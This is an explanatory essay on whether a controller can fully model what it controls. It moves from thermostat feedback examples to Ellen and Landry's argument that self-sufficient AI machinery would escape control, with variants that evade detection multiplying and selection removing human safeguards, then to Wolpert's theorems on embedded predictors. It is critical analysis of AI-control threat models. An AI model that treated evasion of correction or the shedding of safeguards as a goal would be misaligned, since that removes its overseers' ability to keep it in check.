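# Limits to control in complex systems: can a controller fully model what it controls?

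## Control, models, and what completeness and consistency mean

In engineering and in cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines, animals and organisations), control means bringing something into a chosen condition, or keeping it there, despite influences that push it away. A thermostat does this for the temperature of a room. A central bank tries to do it for inflation, much less reliably. The controller, or regulator, is the part that measures, compares the measurement with a goal and acts to reduce the difference. The controlled system is whatever the controller is meant to keep in the chosen condition.

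Controllers usually work from some model of what they control, and these models are always simplifications. People disagree about whether this matters in the long run. Some writers, most of them concerned with artificial intelligence, argue that no controller can hold a complete and consistent model of a system whose parts keep affecting one another and the controller, and that control of such a system must therefore eventually fail. Engineers may reasonably find this puzzling, since aircraft and power stations work even though the models used to control them are incomplete. Much, but not all, of the disagreement is about what the terms mean, and they are easiest to define for a simple system such as an office thermostat.

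### The feedback loop

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office that should stay within 2 °C of 20 °C. The thermostat measures the air temperature, compares it with 20 °C and switches the heating on or off. When it measures again, the new reading includes the effect of what it did a few minutes earlier. Feedback is this return of an effect to its cause. A boiler on a timer has no feedback, so it burns for two hours whether the day is mild or freezing. IEEE's *Control Systems* describes the same cycle for engineered systems in general: sensing the current state, computing a correction, and applying it through actuators such as valves and motors, which do the physical work.

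The state of the office is the set of quantities that, together with later outside influences, determine how it will behave. It includes the heat in the radiators and walls as well as the air temperature. If the radiators are still hot when the heating switches off, the room keeps warming for a while, so two offices that both read 20 °C can be a degree apart ten minutes later. A disturbance is an influence the controller did not choose, such as a cold night, an open window, or thirty people arriving for a meeting. W. Ross Ashby, the British cybernetician whose 1956 work Chin and colleagues build on, used the term "essential variables" for the few quantities that must stay within bounds for the system to count as controlled. The office's only essential variable is its air temperature.

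A model is whatever the controller, or its designer, uses in place of the controlled system to work out what an action will do. A simple thermostat has almost no model, only the built-in assumption that heating makes the room warmer. A better one might store how fast the room loses heat in freezing weather, and use that to start the boiler at six so that the room is warm by nine.

Feedback can fail even when every correction is in the right direction. Call the difference between the office's temperature and 20 °C the deviation. Suppose the deviation stays constant unless the controller acts, and that at each step the controller reduces it by k times its current value. The next deviation is then (1 − k) times the present one. With k = 0.5, a deviation of 4 degrees becomes 2, then 1, and keeps shrinking toward zero. With k = 2.5, the multiplier is −1.5, so an office that is 1 degree too cold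 becomes 1.5 degrees too warm and then 2.25 degrees too cold. The deviation shrinks toward zero only when the multiplier is between −1 and 1.

Engineers call a system stable when deviations die out in this way. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of theorems about what cannot be done, defines stability more loosely, as a tendency to return to the desired set of states after a disturbance. It defines robustness separately, as staying inside that set despite disturbances. An office that drops to 16 °C when someone opens a window and is back at 19 °C half an hour later is stable in this sense but not robust against open windows. The survey also defines a catastrophic outcome as a state from which the system cannot return to the desired set. In the heating example, a frozen and burst pipe comes close.

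### Two parts that feed each other

One thermostat in one room hides the difficulty that the sceptics care about, which appears as soon as two parts act on each other. Take parts A and B, each with a deviation from its normal level. They might be two departments whose backlogs make work for each other. At every step each part halves its own deviation, and each also picks up 0.6 of the other's:

next A = 0.5 × A + 0.6 × B

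next B = 0.5 × B + 0.6 × A

Each part is stable on its own, with a multiplier of 0.5. Adding the two lines gives the sum A + B, which grows by a factor of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 at each step. Subtracting them gives the difference A − B, which is multiplied by 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 at each step, so it alternates in sign and nearly vanishes within a few steps. A and B therefore end up moving together and growing.

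Suppose a controller's model contains both parts, with the correct value of 0.5 for each, but leaves out the coupling. A is disturbed by one unit, and the model then runs forward with nothing else acting on the pair.

| Step | A in fact | B in fact | A in the model | B in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.001 | 0 |
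| 20 | 3.36 | 3.36 | 0.000001 | 0 |

The model predicts decay where there is growth. Its prediction for A, the part that was disturbed, is correct at the first step, so anyone watching only A would see it confirmed at that step. Testing A and B separately would not expose the mistake, because the model describes each part correctly on its own. Some joint tests would miss it too. If a test pushes A up by one unit and B down by one, the sum is zero and the deviations at the next step are −0.1 and 0.1, so the pair looks steadier than either part alone. But no real push is perfectly balanced, and if the sum starts at 0.001 instead of zero, it passes 1 after 73 steps.

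The model omits recursive propagation, in which effects pass from part to part and return, changed, to the parts that caused them. Here, 0.36 of A's deviation returns to A through B two steps later. If the coupling were below 0.5, the sum would shrink, and the model would correctly predict that the deviation dies out, though its figures would still be wrong. The example shows that a model can describe every part correctly and still be wrong about the whole, but it does not show that the pair is beyond control. A controller that kept measuring both parts would notice at the first step that B had moved when the model predicted it would not, and one that measures and acts only on the sum can hold the pair steady.

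### What "complete" can mean

In one sense, a complete model is a record of a system's whole state. Nobody has such a record of an office, let alone an economy. Chin and colleagues remark that measuring an environment with absolute scope or granularity is impossible in almost any real setting. Brcic and Yampolskiy report a theorem that the universe cannot be completely modelled from within, which comes from research on devices that predict and control while being part of the physical universe themselves. The engineers can accept all of this.

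A model is complete for a purpose if it distinguishes every pair of states that the purpose requires it to distinguish. A thermostat has to distinguish 17 °C from 20 °C, but not one carpet colour from another. The purpose has to be named because a model that is complete for keeping people warm becomes incomplete once someone also cares about the gas bill. Chin and colleagues use this sense when they write that the goal determines what is worth sensing, and that the decision-maker's model must capture the features necessary for control.

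The pair of parts shows that a model can be complete in one of these two senses but not the other. The faulty model records both numbers that make up the state at every step, but it fails at forecasting because its rule for how they change is wrong. Someone who knows only the sum is missing half the record and cannot tell (1, 0) from (0.5, 0.5), yet can still forecast the total using just the sum and the factor 1.1. Sceptics are right to ask how anyone knows beforehand what a goal depends on. In the pair it depended on the coupling, which no study of the parts one at a time would have revealed.

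A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Logicians call it complete if, for every statement in its language, either the statement or its negation can be derived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains Kurt Gödel's first theorem, which states that any consistent formal system in which a certain amount of elementary arithmetic can be carried out is incomplete. Adding axioms does not make such a system complete, as long as it stays consistent and a machine can still recognise what counts as an axiom. The theorem concerns what can be derived within a given system, and a statement left undecided in one system is trivially provable in another that takes it as an axiom.

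Some useful theories are complete. One is the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. Alfred Tarski showed in 1948 that the elementary theory of the real numbers with both operations is also complete, as is Euclidean geometry. This matters for control because engineers write many of their equations in real numbers. Tarski's language can express any question about where the two parts will stand after ten steps, or after ten thousand, and the theory settles it. The same does not hold in general for questions about all future steps at once, because the language cannot single out the whole numbers. A complete theory may also cover very little, as Euclidean geometry does, which answers every question in its own language but does not cover heating.

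### What "consistent" can mean

In logic, a system is consistent if it never derives both a statement and its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an inconsistent system derives every statement and is therefore trivially complete. Logical completeness is thus worth asking about only for consistent systems.

Writers on control often need a different property, that a model's predictions stay true when someone acts on them. Suppose the thermostat's model forecasts 15 °C by morning, so the thermostat turns the heating on and the morning reading is 19 °C. The forecast contained no contradiction, but it was false because the controller acted on it. This is simple to repair by making the forecast conditional, 15 °C with the heating off and 19 °C with it on, and letting the controller choose. Chin and colleagues ask for roughly this when they require a good decision to allow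 for its own effects, including later ones. The repair is harder when the forecast itself changes the behaviour it predicts. A forecast of a petrol shortage can come true because people believe it and empty the pumps, and another forecast may fail because people believe it.

### Sliding between the senses

Much of the dispute over the limits of control comes from switching between these senses partway through an argument. Nobody can record the whole state of the Earth, but it may still be possible to record everything a particular goal depends on. To rule that out, one has to argue that the goal depends on nearly everything. That may be true in systems where tiny differences grow fast, but then the limit on control comes mainly from that growth, not from the incomplete record.

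Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines complete control as full predictability of an AI's actions together with total adherence to safety requirements, and lists incompleteness first among five constraints that make it unattainable. "Complete" in this definition refers to prediction and obedience, whereas in Gödel's theorem it refers to what a formal system can derive. Connecting the two requires a further premise linking what a machine will do to what some formal system can prove about it, and that premise needs the most scrutiny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls attempts to apply the theorems elsewhere in philosophy, such as to the nature of the mind, "more controversial" than the theorems themselves. A system can also meet its requirements without being fully predictable. For example, the office stays between 18 and 22 °C even though no one can predict its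 temperature at 3.17 tomorrow afternoon to a hundredth of a degree.

Engineers can also use "complete" loosely. A designer who calls her model complete may mean only that it passed the tests she thought of, and the model without the coupling would pass many such tests.

### Two definitions of control

"Control" has at least two meanings in the current literature. Brcic and Yampolskiy hold that system A controls system B if A can "influence system B to achieve A's desired subset of state space". They add that such control is not enough for safety, since people often choose unsafe things. Remmelt Ellen, who has done the most to bring the case against long-run control of AI to other safety researchers, uses the same definition word for word. The definition doesn't specify how long the influence must last or how reliably it must work. Ellen's *Limits to Control* (2025) specifies the duration,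 defining "long term" as for ever in theory and hundreds of years in practice. It also adds a requirement for controlling fully autonomous AI, which Ellen defines as artificial components that keep learning from their surroundings and maintain themselves without humans or any other organic life. In his account, controlling such an AI takes a loop that tracks effects internally and then corrects them externally. A thermostat that has kept an office warm for thirty winters easily meets the original definition, but no thermostat would meet a definition that required control to last for ever.

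Chin and colleagues define control as the "setting and getting of goals". The goals must be plausibly attainable and success must be reliable, though how reliable depends on the case. Their example from computer engineering is equipment that should run properly 95% of the time. The result must also not be a foregone conclusion, so wanting the sun to rise does not count as controlling it. On this definition the thermostat controls nothing, because it sets no goals. The people in the office use it to control the temperature, and if the landlord locks the dial at 20 °C when they would like 17, they lose some of that control even though the device works perfectly. Under Brcic and Yampolskiy's definition, loosely applied to a device, the thermostat's control of the room is unaffected.

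The wider definition also has critics from the opposite side. Watson and Brezovec, in 2025 work that Chin and colleagues discuss, argue that outsiders can only perturb a social system and never control it. They instead recommend "attunement", which means watching how the system operates and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues answer that anyone who reliably gets the intended result this way is in control, imperfectly but meaningfully. That seems right, so this disagreement is mostly about vocabulary.

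The two definitions differ in whether people can change the goal. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, people who can set goals can also reset them, so a group that cannot reach one state may settle for another and still be in control. The definition does not require humans to control AI systems, as long as humans can still get what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food. No one can lower Ellen's goal in this way, because by safety he means that conditions on Earth stay within the range that humans need to survive.

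Ellen, who credits the systems theorist Forrest Landry with the reasoning, holds that a self-sustaining AI would set off more effects than any controller could track and correct, and that the lethal ones would eventually prevail. Control engineers and cyberneticians answer that a controller needs to model only what its goal depends on, and that feedback can make up for much of what the model leaves out. Logicians and computer scientists have proved narrower results about what a predictor inside a system can predict about that system, and about questions that no program can answer in every case. How far those results apply to practical control is also disputed.

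## The case that control must eventually fail

Landry and Ellen argue that a hypothetical self-sustaining AI would eventually make the Earth unlivable for people, whatever its makers intended. Their argument concerns only such a system and does not imply that thermostats fail. Ellen presented it to AI safety researchers in an essay, *The Control Problem* (2023), as a set of definitions and a chain of informal steps. He left out Landry's formal reasoning to keep the essay short.

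### Machinery that maintains itself

The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most people take to mean software that can do nearly any intellectual task. Ellen redefines it as "self-sufficient learning machinery", which is close to the fully autonomous AI of his later definitions. Self-sufficient means that it needs no living thing to produce or maintain its parts, and learning means that it rearranges those parts according to outcomes it tracks in many domains. Machinery means connected components of hard artificial material, which stay solid and inert at the temperatures and pressures people live in. He prefers "machinery" to "machine" because he doesn't mean a single agent with fixed boundaries. A fully automated economy, with its own mines, power stations and chip factories, would qualify even if no one program ran it. Nothing like this exists, since people still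 dig the ore and repair the factories.

Much of the argument follows from this definition. Parts wear out, so machinery that lasts must keep making new ones, and some of these will differ from the old. Something like natural selection can then act on this changing population. And because the machinery does not depend on people, it loses nothing when they are harmed.

In *Limits to Control*, Ellen defines a fundamental limit as an absolute limit on the capacity to reach some states rather than others. It comes from physics or from the way a system passes signals, not from practical obstacles. A sensor too coarse to notice a leak is a practical obstacle, because someone can buy a better sensor. The speed of light is a fundamental limit, because no equipment can send a signal from Mars to Earth any faster.

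Ellen draws two separate conclusions from such limits. The first, uncontainability, is that no method can provide a sound statistical guarantee that the long-run chance of the machinery causing human extinction stays below some reasonable percentage. The second, convergence, is that this chance approaches certainty. Convergence is a much stronger claim. The owner of an old house may be unable to guarantee that its chance of burning down is under 1%, and the house may still stand for another two centuries. Ellen thinks uncontainability alone is reason enough never to build AGI, which is defensible as a rule of caution. But the claim that control must eventually fail requires convergence.

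### The five-step loop

In Ellen's account, controlling such machinery means repeating five steps: detect, model, simulate, compare and correct. Suppose a solvent leaks from an automated chip factory into the groundwater. The machinery has to detect the leak, or something the leak affects. It must then fit the readings into a model of its surroundings, simulate where the solvent will go, compare the outcome with reference values for what people can tolerate, and act to correct the difference.

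Ellen sees a limit at every step. Sensors sit in particular places, noise drowns out signals that travel far, and compressing the readings for storage loses detail. Modelling is limited because the machinery is part of a larger and more complicated environment. Ellen cites the good regulator theorem here, a disputed result about whether a controller must contain a model. He also asks how the machinery could model code it has not yet learned from inputs it has not yet received. Simulation is limited because computing the outcome of some processes takes as many steps as letting them happen, and because tiny differences in chaotic systems grow until the forecast is useless.

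Comparison is also difficult because the machinery must weigh unlike effects against one another. Ellen likens this to the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items to pack for the greatest value within a weight limit. No known method quickly finds the best answer in every case. Someone must also choose the reference values, and people's values conflict. Correction takes time, acts locally on effects that may have spread widely, and changes what the sensors read next and therefore what the machinery learns.

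Ellen poses most of these limits as questions for academics and writes that dozens of impossibility results "seem applicable", so the essay is partly a research agenda. Some of the limits are also weaker than they look. For example, no known algorithm quickly finds the best packing for every knapsack, but fast algorithms can find very good packings, and keeping people alive does not obviously require the best one.

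Ellen argues that alignment, or building an AI that wants what people want, does not avoid the loop, because any method of alignment has to work through it. In another posting of the essay, he explains that noise in the machinery's interactions can grow into large deviations, so the machinery must keep checking what its actions have led to. A commenter proposed giving an AI a goal defined so precisely that its meaning would survive any change in how the AI understands the world, and then leaving the AI alone. Ellen answered that the AI might understand the goal perfectly and still fail to model most of the side effects of pursuing it. That seems right, though he leaves open how many of those side effects matter.

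According to Ellen, the effects that escape control at each step compound across the steps. Suppose each of the five steps handles 90% of the effects that reach it. One pass through all five then handles 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the effects and misses 41%. But the loop repeats, so later passes can catch what earlier ones missed. If the misses on each pass are independent of those on the others, three passes leave about 7% of the effects uncorrected, and ten leave roughly one in 7,500.

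This changes if no sensor can detect some of the effects. Suppose these make up 2% of the total and the loop works as before on the other 98%. Three passes then leave about 9% uncorrected and ten leave 2%. A thousand passes would still leave 2%, and the argument that control must eventually fail depends on this remainder.

Sensors may detect an effect's consequences even when they cannot detect the effect itself. An office thermostat cannot detect an open window, but it corrects for one because the window chills the air it measures. Similarly, every chemical sensor in the district might miss the solvent, but people could still discover it when fish die. An effect permanently defeats the control loop only if it is dangerous and its consequences stay hidden until it is too late to reverse them. How common such effects are depends largely on how fast errors grow compared with how fast a controller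 can respond.

### Control possible and control necessary

Ellen grants that all control is incomplete, but he argues that self-sufficient machinery would need more control than is possible. He thinks the possible control is limited because the machinery's control signals would be a tiny subset of all the physical signals passing through its environment. But a small share of the signals can be enough. A thermostat sends one on-off signal into a room that contains roughly 10²⁷ molecules of air, and it can keep the room warm because only the average energy of those molecules matters for that purpose.

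A better reason is Ellen's claim that a system can control a smaller share of its own effects as its components become more numerous and complex. Ten components make 45 pairs that might affect each other, and a thousand make 499,500. If the capacity for control grows only in proportion to the number of components, it falls further behind the number of pairs with each addition. Engineers therefore build systems so that most parts cannot affect most others. Ellen would answer that learning machinery keeps reconnecting its own parts, so nobody can count on the original partitions.

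In discussing how much control is necessary, he distinguishes users' local control over a product from the comprehensive, automatic control that would keep a self-spreading technology from doing global harm over the long term. Only the second kind would be enough. He adds that there are many more ways to break the conditions people depend on than to sustain them, which is plausible, since human bodies tolerate narrow ranges of temperature, pressure and chemistry. But the essay gives no unit for measuring either amount of control and no estimate of either, so the inequality is a conjecture. Landry and Ellen believe it mainly because they think whatever is left uncontrolled would not be random.

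### Selection for what escapes correction

Most uncorrected effects of the machinery would do nothing in particular. A few would happen to help the parts that produced them last longer or multiply. Those parts would become more common, and so would their effects. No one has to intend this, and the machinery need not represent it in its code. Ellen compares it to the evolution of flight in small dinosaurs, which had no plan to turn the filaments on their forelimbs into feathers.

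Correction can make the problem worse. If the controller removes only the harmful variants it can detect, the others are free to multiply. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful variants of some component, of which the controller can detect 990. Each variant doubles every generation, and the controller then removes 60% of the detectable ones, so their number falls by 20% each generation. After ten generations, about 106 detectable variants and 10,240 undetectable ones remain, so the undetectable share has risen from 1% to 99%. Anyone who counted only the detectable variants would conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

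The result depends on the rate of growth. If the number of undetectable variants shrank by a tenth each generation, three or four would be left after ten generations. Their share of the harmful variants would still have risen to about 3%, even though they were dying out. So selection favors evasion wherever correction is imperfect and variants pass on their traits, but the variants that evade correction accumulate only if they more than replace themselves. Ellen argues that they would, because their effects sustain them.

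He calls the long-run result substrate-needs convergence, a substrate being the material that something consists of. Artificial parts need different conditions from living bodies. Makers of silicon chips melt their raw material at more than 1,400 °C, and the finished chips compute best when very cold. People could survive neither. Temperature is the simplest example, and machinery could control it locally, but Ellen supposes that parts would need innumerable other conditions, most of which no built-in controller could track. Over many generations, selection across the whole population would favour parts that happened to shift their surroundings toward those conditions, until the planet suited machinery and no longer suited people. This process doesn't require any intention, unlike the better-known instrumental convergence, in which an AI deliberately gathers resources because they are useful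 for almost any goal.

Ellen's comparison with disease is the most persuasive part of this. *Toxoplasma* is a parasite that infects rats and removes their fear of the smell of cats, so that cats eat the rats and the parasite reaches its next host. A rat is far more capable than a few single cells, but this does not protect it. Animals keep their defences against infection because ancestors with better defences left more descendants. By contrast, a safeguard that people impose on self-sufficient machinery for their own benefit would use the machinery's resources and give it nothing in return, which on this view makes those people the parasites in evolutionary terms. Ellen therefore expects selection to remove the safeguard, much as it would remove an immune system that killed useful gut bacteria.

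Landry estimates that the process would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. Life on Earth took about 3.7 billion years to produce a species that could start a mass extinction. Ellen explains the difference by arguing that the first self-sufficient machinery could reuse functions people had already built into software, copy code almost without moving matter, and make new hardware in days or months, and that the present Earth is much further from what machinery needs than from what people need. These are reasons to expect machinery to evolve faster than animals, but Ellen offers no calculation that gets from them to 500 years.

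### What "eventually" requires

People often reason that anything with some chance of happening every year must eventually happen. This is true if the yearly chance stays the same. The yearly risk is the chance of catastrophic failure in a given year, assuming there has been none before. To find the chance of getting through several years without failure, we subtract each year's risk from one and multiply the results. With a constant risk of 0.1%, the chance of no failure is 90% after a century, 61% after 500 years and 37% after a thousand, and it approaches zero as the years go on.

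But the yearly risk of failure may change. If it starts at 0.1% and falls each year by 1% of its current value, all the yearly risks add up to only 0.1, and the chance of never failing is about 90%. Failure is certain only if the sum of the yearly risks is infinite or the risk in some year is 100%.

| Yearly risk | Chance of no failure in 500 years | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 61% | 0 |
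| 0.1% at first, falling by 1% of itself each year | 91% | 90% |
| 0.1% divided by the number of the year | 99.3% | 0 |
| 0.01% at first, growing by 1% of itself each year | 24% | 0 |

In the third row, the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and falls to half of that in the second year, a third in the third year, and so on. The sum of these risks grows without bound, though extremely slowly, so failure is certain eventually. Yet the chance of having failed would not reach one half for more than 10³⁰⁰ years. A proof that failure is certain would therefore be of little use without some estimate of when it will happen.

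The selection argument is important because it gives a reason to expect the fourth row. If undetected harmful variants accumulate, the yearly risk rises, and a system that starts ten times safer than the one in the first row is more likely than that system to have failed by year 500. If its overseers instead learn from near misses and improve their safeguards faster than new dangers appear, the second row is closer to the truth. Whether the risk rises or falls is an empirical question. We cannot infer the answer from the incompleteness of the controller's model, because the model could be incomplete in any of the four cases.

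*Fundamental Controllability Limits*, an earlier version of Ellen's definitions, put the long term at more than a thousand years in practice. He later wrote of hundreds of years, and of decades to centuries in *The Control Problem*. Over such periods, the size of the risk matters more than whether it eventually adds up to certainty. A constant yearly risk would have to be about 0.9% for failure within 500 years to be 99% likely, and no one has derived a yearly risk from the limits on the five steps.

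### The objections and Ellen's replies

The longest public exchange about the argument took place in the comments under *The Control Problem*, mainly between Ellen and a reader named Mitchell. Mitchell liked the ecological perspective and agreed that the physical needs of machines could shape the long run more than the purposes anyone gives them. But he thought Ellen weakened the idea by presenting it as a logical necessity. At best, he wrote, these were reasons to think that safe control was unachievable in practice and that building such machinery was unwise. Ellen replied that practical unsolvability would also be enough to justify restricting AI development. That may be true for policy, but it does not answer Mitchell's objection, because a practical difficulty, unlike a logical impossibility, can become easier to overcome.

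Mitchell also pointed out that the machines could settle elsewhere in the solar system. Ellen answered that a population does not make decisions, so expecting all the machinery to leave would be like expecting an invasive species in Australia to agree to move to another island. Even if only some parts stayed behind, the people on Earth would be doomed. Mitchell asked why restraint should be impossible when human societies maintain it for generations. He gave the example of Hindus in India, most of whom have never accepted eating cows, though beef would feed people, and suggested that a civilisation of AIs might similarly maintain a culture of leaving the biosphere alone.

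Ellen gave several answers to this. Hinduism is about 4,000 years old, which is short by the standards of evolution. Cows are mammals with nearly the same needs as people, and they give milk, so both sides benefit. And some people in India do slaughter cows, whereas restraint among the machines would have to be virtually universal to keep people safe. The first answer looks odd beside Landry's estimate of 500 years, but it is more convincing if one counts generations. Four thousand years is about 160 human generations, and machinery that replaced its parts every month would go through as many in a little over 13 years. The last answer is stronger, but it assumes that a few defecting machines could grow unchecked by the rest. Restraint would not have to be universal if the other machines could find and stop them, which is mostly how human societies handle crime.

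Mitchell then suggested massively redundant safeguards, all of which would have to fail at once for anything to go wrong. Ellen accepted that redundancy works for complicated systems in stable conditions, such as aircraft software, where engineers know what they have to keep safe. But he objected that learning machinery would keep changing how it functions, in ways the original safeguards were not designed to handle. He also denied that error-correcting codes could keep the safeguards constant. That dispute is about whether fallible correctors can correct one another.

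In a separate discussion, another reader asked why failures should build up at all. Failures in highly automated semiconductor factories do not accumulate to the point of killing everyone inside, because people and machines notice errors and fix them. Ellen replied that the factories are also protected by their need for workers, suppliers and customers. If too many workers died, others would refuse to work there. Machinery that needed no people would lose that protection and have only its control mechanisms left. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument, because the danger now comes from the machinery's independence from people, which the limits on sensing and modelling do not create. An obvious precaution would be to keep the machinery dependent on people.

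Mitchell said it would be easy to describe toy worlds in which an intelligent system models and manages its own evolution. His most searching question was what makes this impossible in the real world for every possible mind, however good its control theory. Ellen answered with what he calls a fundamental inequality. Selection works through all the physical effects of the machinery on its surroundings, while a controller works only through the few that it can sense and act on. Greater intelligence does not close the gap, he argued, because it runs on more components, which are themselves subject to selection. A reader of the exchange told Ellen that the claim that evolution would overwhelm every effort at control seemed "more asserted than proven". That is fair, because the inequality compares how many effects each process works through, and the thermostat shows that a controller can succeed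 with very few.

Ellen asks critics to name a false premise or a faulty step instead of offering counterexamples, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that engineers can remove the risk. That is the right place for it when deciding whether to build such machinery. But Landry and Ellen also claim that safe control is impossible. They bear the burden of proving that claim, and one sound counterexample would refute it.

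### The missing proof

Ellen has written that he never claimed to have a mathematical proof. He claims that Landry worked the argument through in his own formal notation, which is not mathematics, and that Ellen probed it for a year and a half and found it sound. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* (2024), the plan for a project to supply the mathematics, acknowledges that no one had constructed a theorem in mathematical notation that proves uncontainability from empirically sound premises. Landry's version combines computer programs with precise analytical language, which other researchers find hard to follow. He needed eight hours of conversation to explain one simplified model of it to Anders Sandberg, a researcher known for picking up new fields quickly.

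In the plan, Sandberg describes that model, which replaces the AGI with a family of functions that take in strings of ones and zeros and return a one or a zero. The functions differ in the size of the circuit needed to compute them and in their "hashiness", meaning how thoroughly they mix their input. In a very hashy function, changing one digit of the input can change the output in a way nobody can predict without running the whole computation. The team would then ask whether a control system could keep the output within a desired set, and how its resources would have to grow as the functions became larger and hashier. If safe and lethal outputs were thoroughly mixed together, a controller simpler than the AGI might be unable to tell them apart in time. The mathematics could not show whether a real AI acting on a real planet resembles such a function.

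Ellen led the project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, with Thibaud Veron and Aybars Kocoglu as team members, Sandberg as research lead and Landry as supervisor. The team planned to draft at least one paper by April 2025. Even complete success would have covered only uncontainability, because the plan left convergence on extinction for later work. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025), the camp's list of results, describes the project only as a "first, exploratory step" toward finding which quantities matter for controlling an agent. The team asked whether the resources for control grow steadily, exponentially or in sudden jumps, and the list reports no theorem from the project. No paper by Sandberg, Kocoglu and Veron appears to have come out since.

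The same circle planned to meet at the University of Louisville in Kentucky from 11 to 13 June 2025 for a workshop called Limits to Control. The programme had Sandberg speaking on whether any of the theoretical limits "actually tell us anything", Veron presenting toy models of control, and Landry leading a discussion of recursive feedback. The organisers hoped to publish a summary of agreements and open questions afterwards, but none seems to have appeared.

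## Why a controller inside a system cannot predict all of it

The self-sustaining machinery in Ellen's argument would have to model surroundings that include the machinery itself. This makes it an embedded controller, one that is part of the system it models. Most proofs about what such a controller cannot know build on two short arguments. One relies on counting states, and the other on a hypothetical part of the system that does the opposite of whatever the controller predicts.

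### Counting states

A system of 12 switches, each either on or off, has 2¹² = 4,096 possible states. Suppose ten of the switches hold the controller's record, which is everything it can store about the system. The record can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different values. For each value, the other two switches can be in any of four combinations, so the controller cannot tell which of four states the system is in. A different code would not help, because 4,096 states divided among 1,024 values always average four per value.

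The record has fewer states to distinguish if some never occur. Suppose an electrician wires the two outside switches so that they always copy two of the switches in the record. Only 1,024 states are then possible, and the record distinguishes all of them. A small record can also describe a particular state of a large system, as the phrase "all switches off" does for a system of any size. But if more states can occur than there are descriptions, the record cannot have a different description for each one.

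Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved without relying on counting that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance plays a part in how they change. If two states of the whole system differ only outside the observer, the observer is in the same condition in both, so nothing in the observer can register the difference. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) disputes Breuer's further conclusions about quantum measurement, but accepts that at least one such pair of states exists whenever there is anything substantial outside the observer. Unlimited memory therefore does not help, which counting alone could not have shown, because an infinite record can have as many readings as an infinite system has states.

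The controller's record may still contain everything needed for a particular purpose. One bit is enough if the controller only has to know whether three particular switches are all on, but the record is too small for a purpose that requires 2,000 distinctions.

### A part that does the opposite

Even with enough memory, a controller may be unable to predict a system that responds to its forecasts. For example, a computer could display a forecast of whether a lamp will be on or off at noon, while a relay sets the lamp to the opposite of whatever the display shows. Either forecast would be wrong, even if the computer had unlimited speed and a perfect description of the relay.

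Yet the computer's operator knows everything she needs to predict the lamp. She could set the display to "on", write "the lamp will be off" on a card, seal it in an envelope and be right. A forecast fails only if it reaches the relay. She also has complete control of the lamp even though the displayed predictions are always wrong, since she can light it whenever she likes by displaying "off".

Philosophers first used this kind of argument to attack determinism. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even under strict Newtonian mechanics, no predicting machine could answer every question about its own future in advance. Donald MacKay, who studied the brain as an information system, applied a similar idea to free choice in 1960. Suppose a scientist works out from a complete description of a woman's brain that she will choose tea. If she hears the prediction and believes it, her brain changes and the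 description is out of date. MacKay concluded that even if her brain is a deterministic machine, there is no complete prediction that she must accept before she chooses.

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, objects to MacKay's claim that a prediction cannot allow for the effect of someone's learning it. Control engineers routinely allow for such effects by using adaptive control, in which the controller revises its model as it runs, and by using Bellman's equations to choose each action in a way that accounts for later choices. The objection is sound for many predictions, but it cannot make the forecast on the lamp's display correct.

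In 1965 Michael Scriven dropped the requirement that anybody announce the prediction. He imagined someone who wants to avoid being predicted and has the same data, laws and computing power as the predictor. This avoider could work out the prediction alone and then do something else. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both sides could finish their calculations. The predictor has to simulate an avoider who is simulating the predictor, so the time each needs depends on the time the other takes. If each needs to spend a minute more than the other, they cannot both finish. Whoever has more time succeeds, and Scriven's argument does not guarantee that this will be the avoider.

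### Wolpert's theorems

Wolpert turned the argument into theorems about any physical device that predicts, observes or remembers. His definitions are abstract because he wanted results that would hold under any laws of physics.

Let U be the set of all complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. A device is a pair of functions on U. Its setup, X, describes how someone has prepared it, including the question they want answered. Its conclusion, Y, is "yes" in some histories and "no" in others. Let Γ be any feature of histories, such as tomorrow's weather, with at least two possible values. The device *weakly infers* Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that in every history where X = x, Y correctly answers the question "Does Γ equal γ?"

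For any device, there is a yes-or-no feature that it does not weakly infer. The proof uses the defiant lamp again. Let the feature Γ be "yes" exactly when the device's answer Y is "no". The device then always gives the wrong answer when asked whether Γ is "yes". However, for any feature, there is some device that weakly infers it.

Two devices are *distinguishable* if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Wolpert proves that no two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other. If they could, one setup of the first device would guarantee that Y₁ equals Y₂, and one setup of the second would guarantee that Y₂ is the opposite of Y₁. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups occur together in some history, where Y₁ would have to equal its own opposite, which is impossible.

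He also defines a stronger relation. Device A *strongly infers* device B if, for every setup of B and every yes-or-no question about B's conclusion, A has a setup that forces B into that setup and guarantees that A's answer is correct. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable, so at most one device in any universe could strongly infer all the others. Wolpert calls this result, partly as a joke, a "monotheism theorem".

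None of this depends on chaos, quantum mechanics or limits on computing power, or on whether the device answers before or after the event. Wolpert's follow-up, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), considers adding a second predictor to handle the feature that the first cannot predict, and an overseer to choose between them. This does not help, because the overseer and both predictors together make up one larger device, and there is some other feature that it cannot predict.

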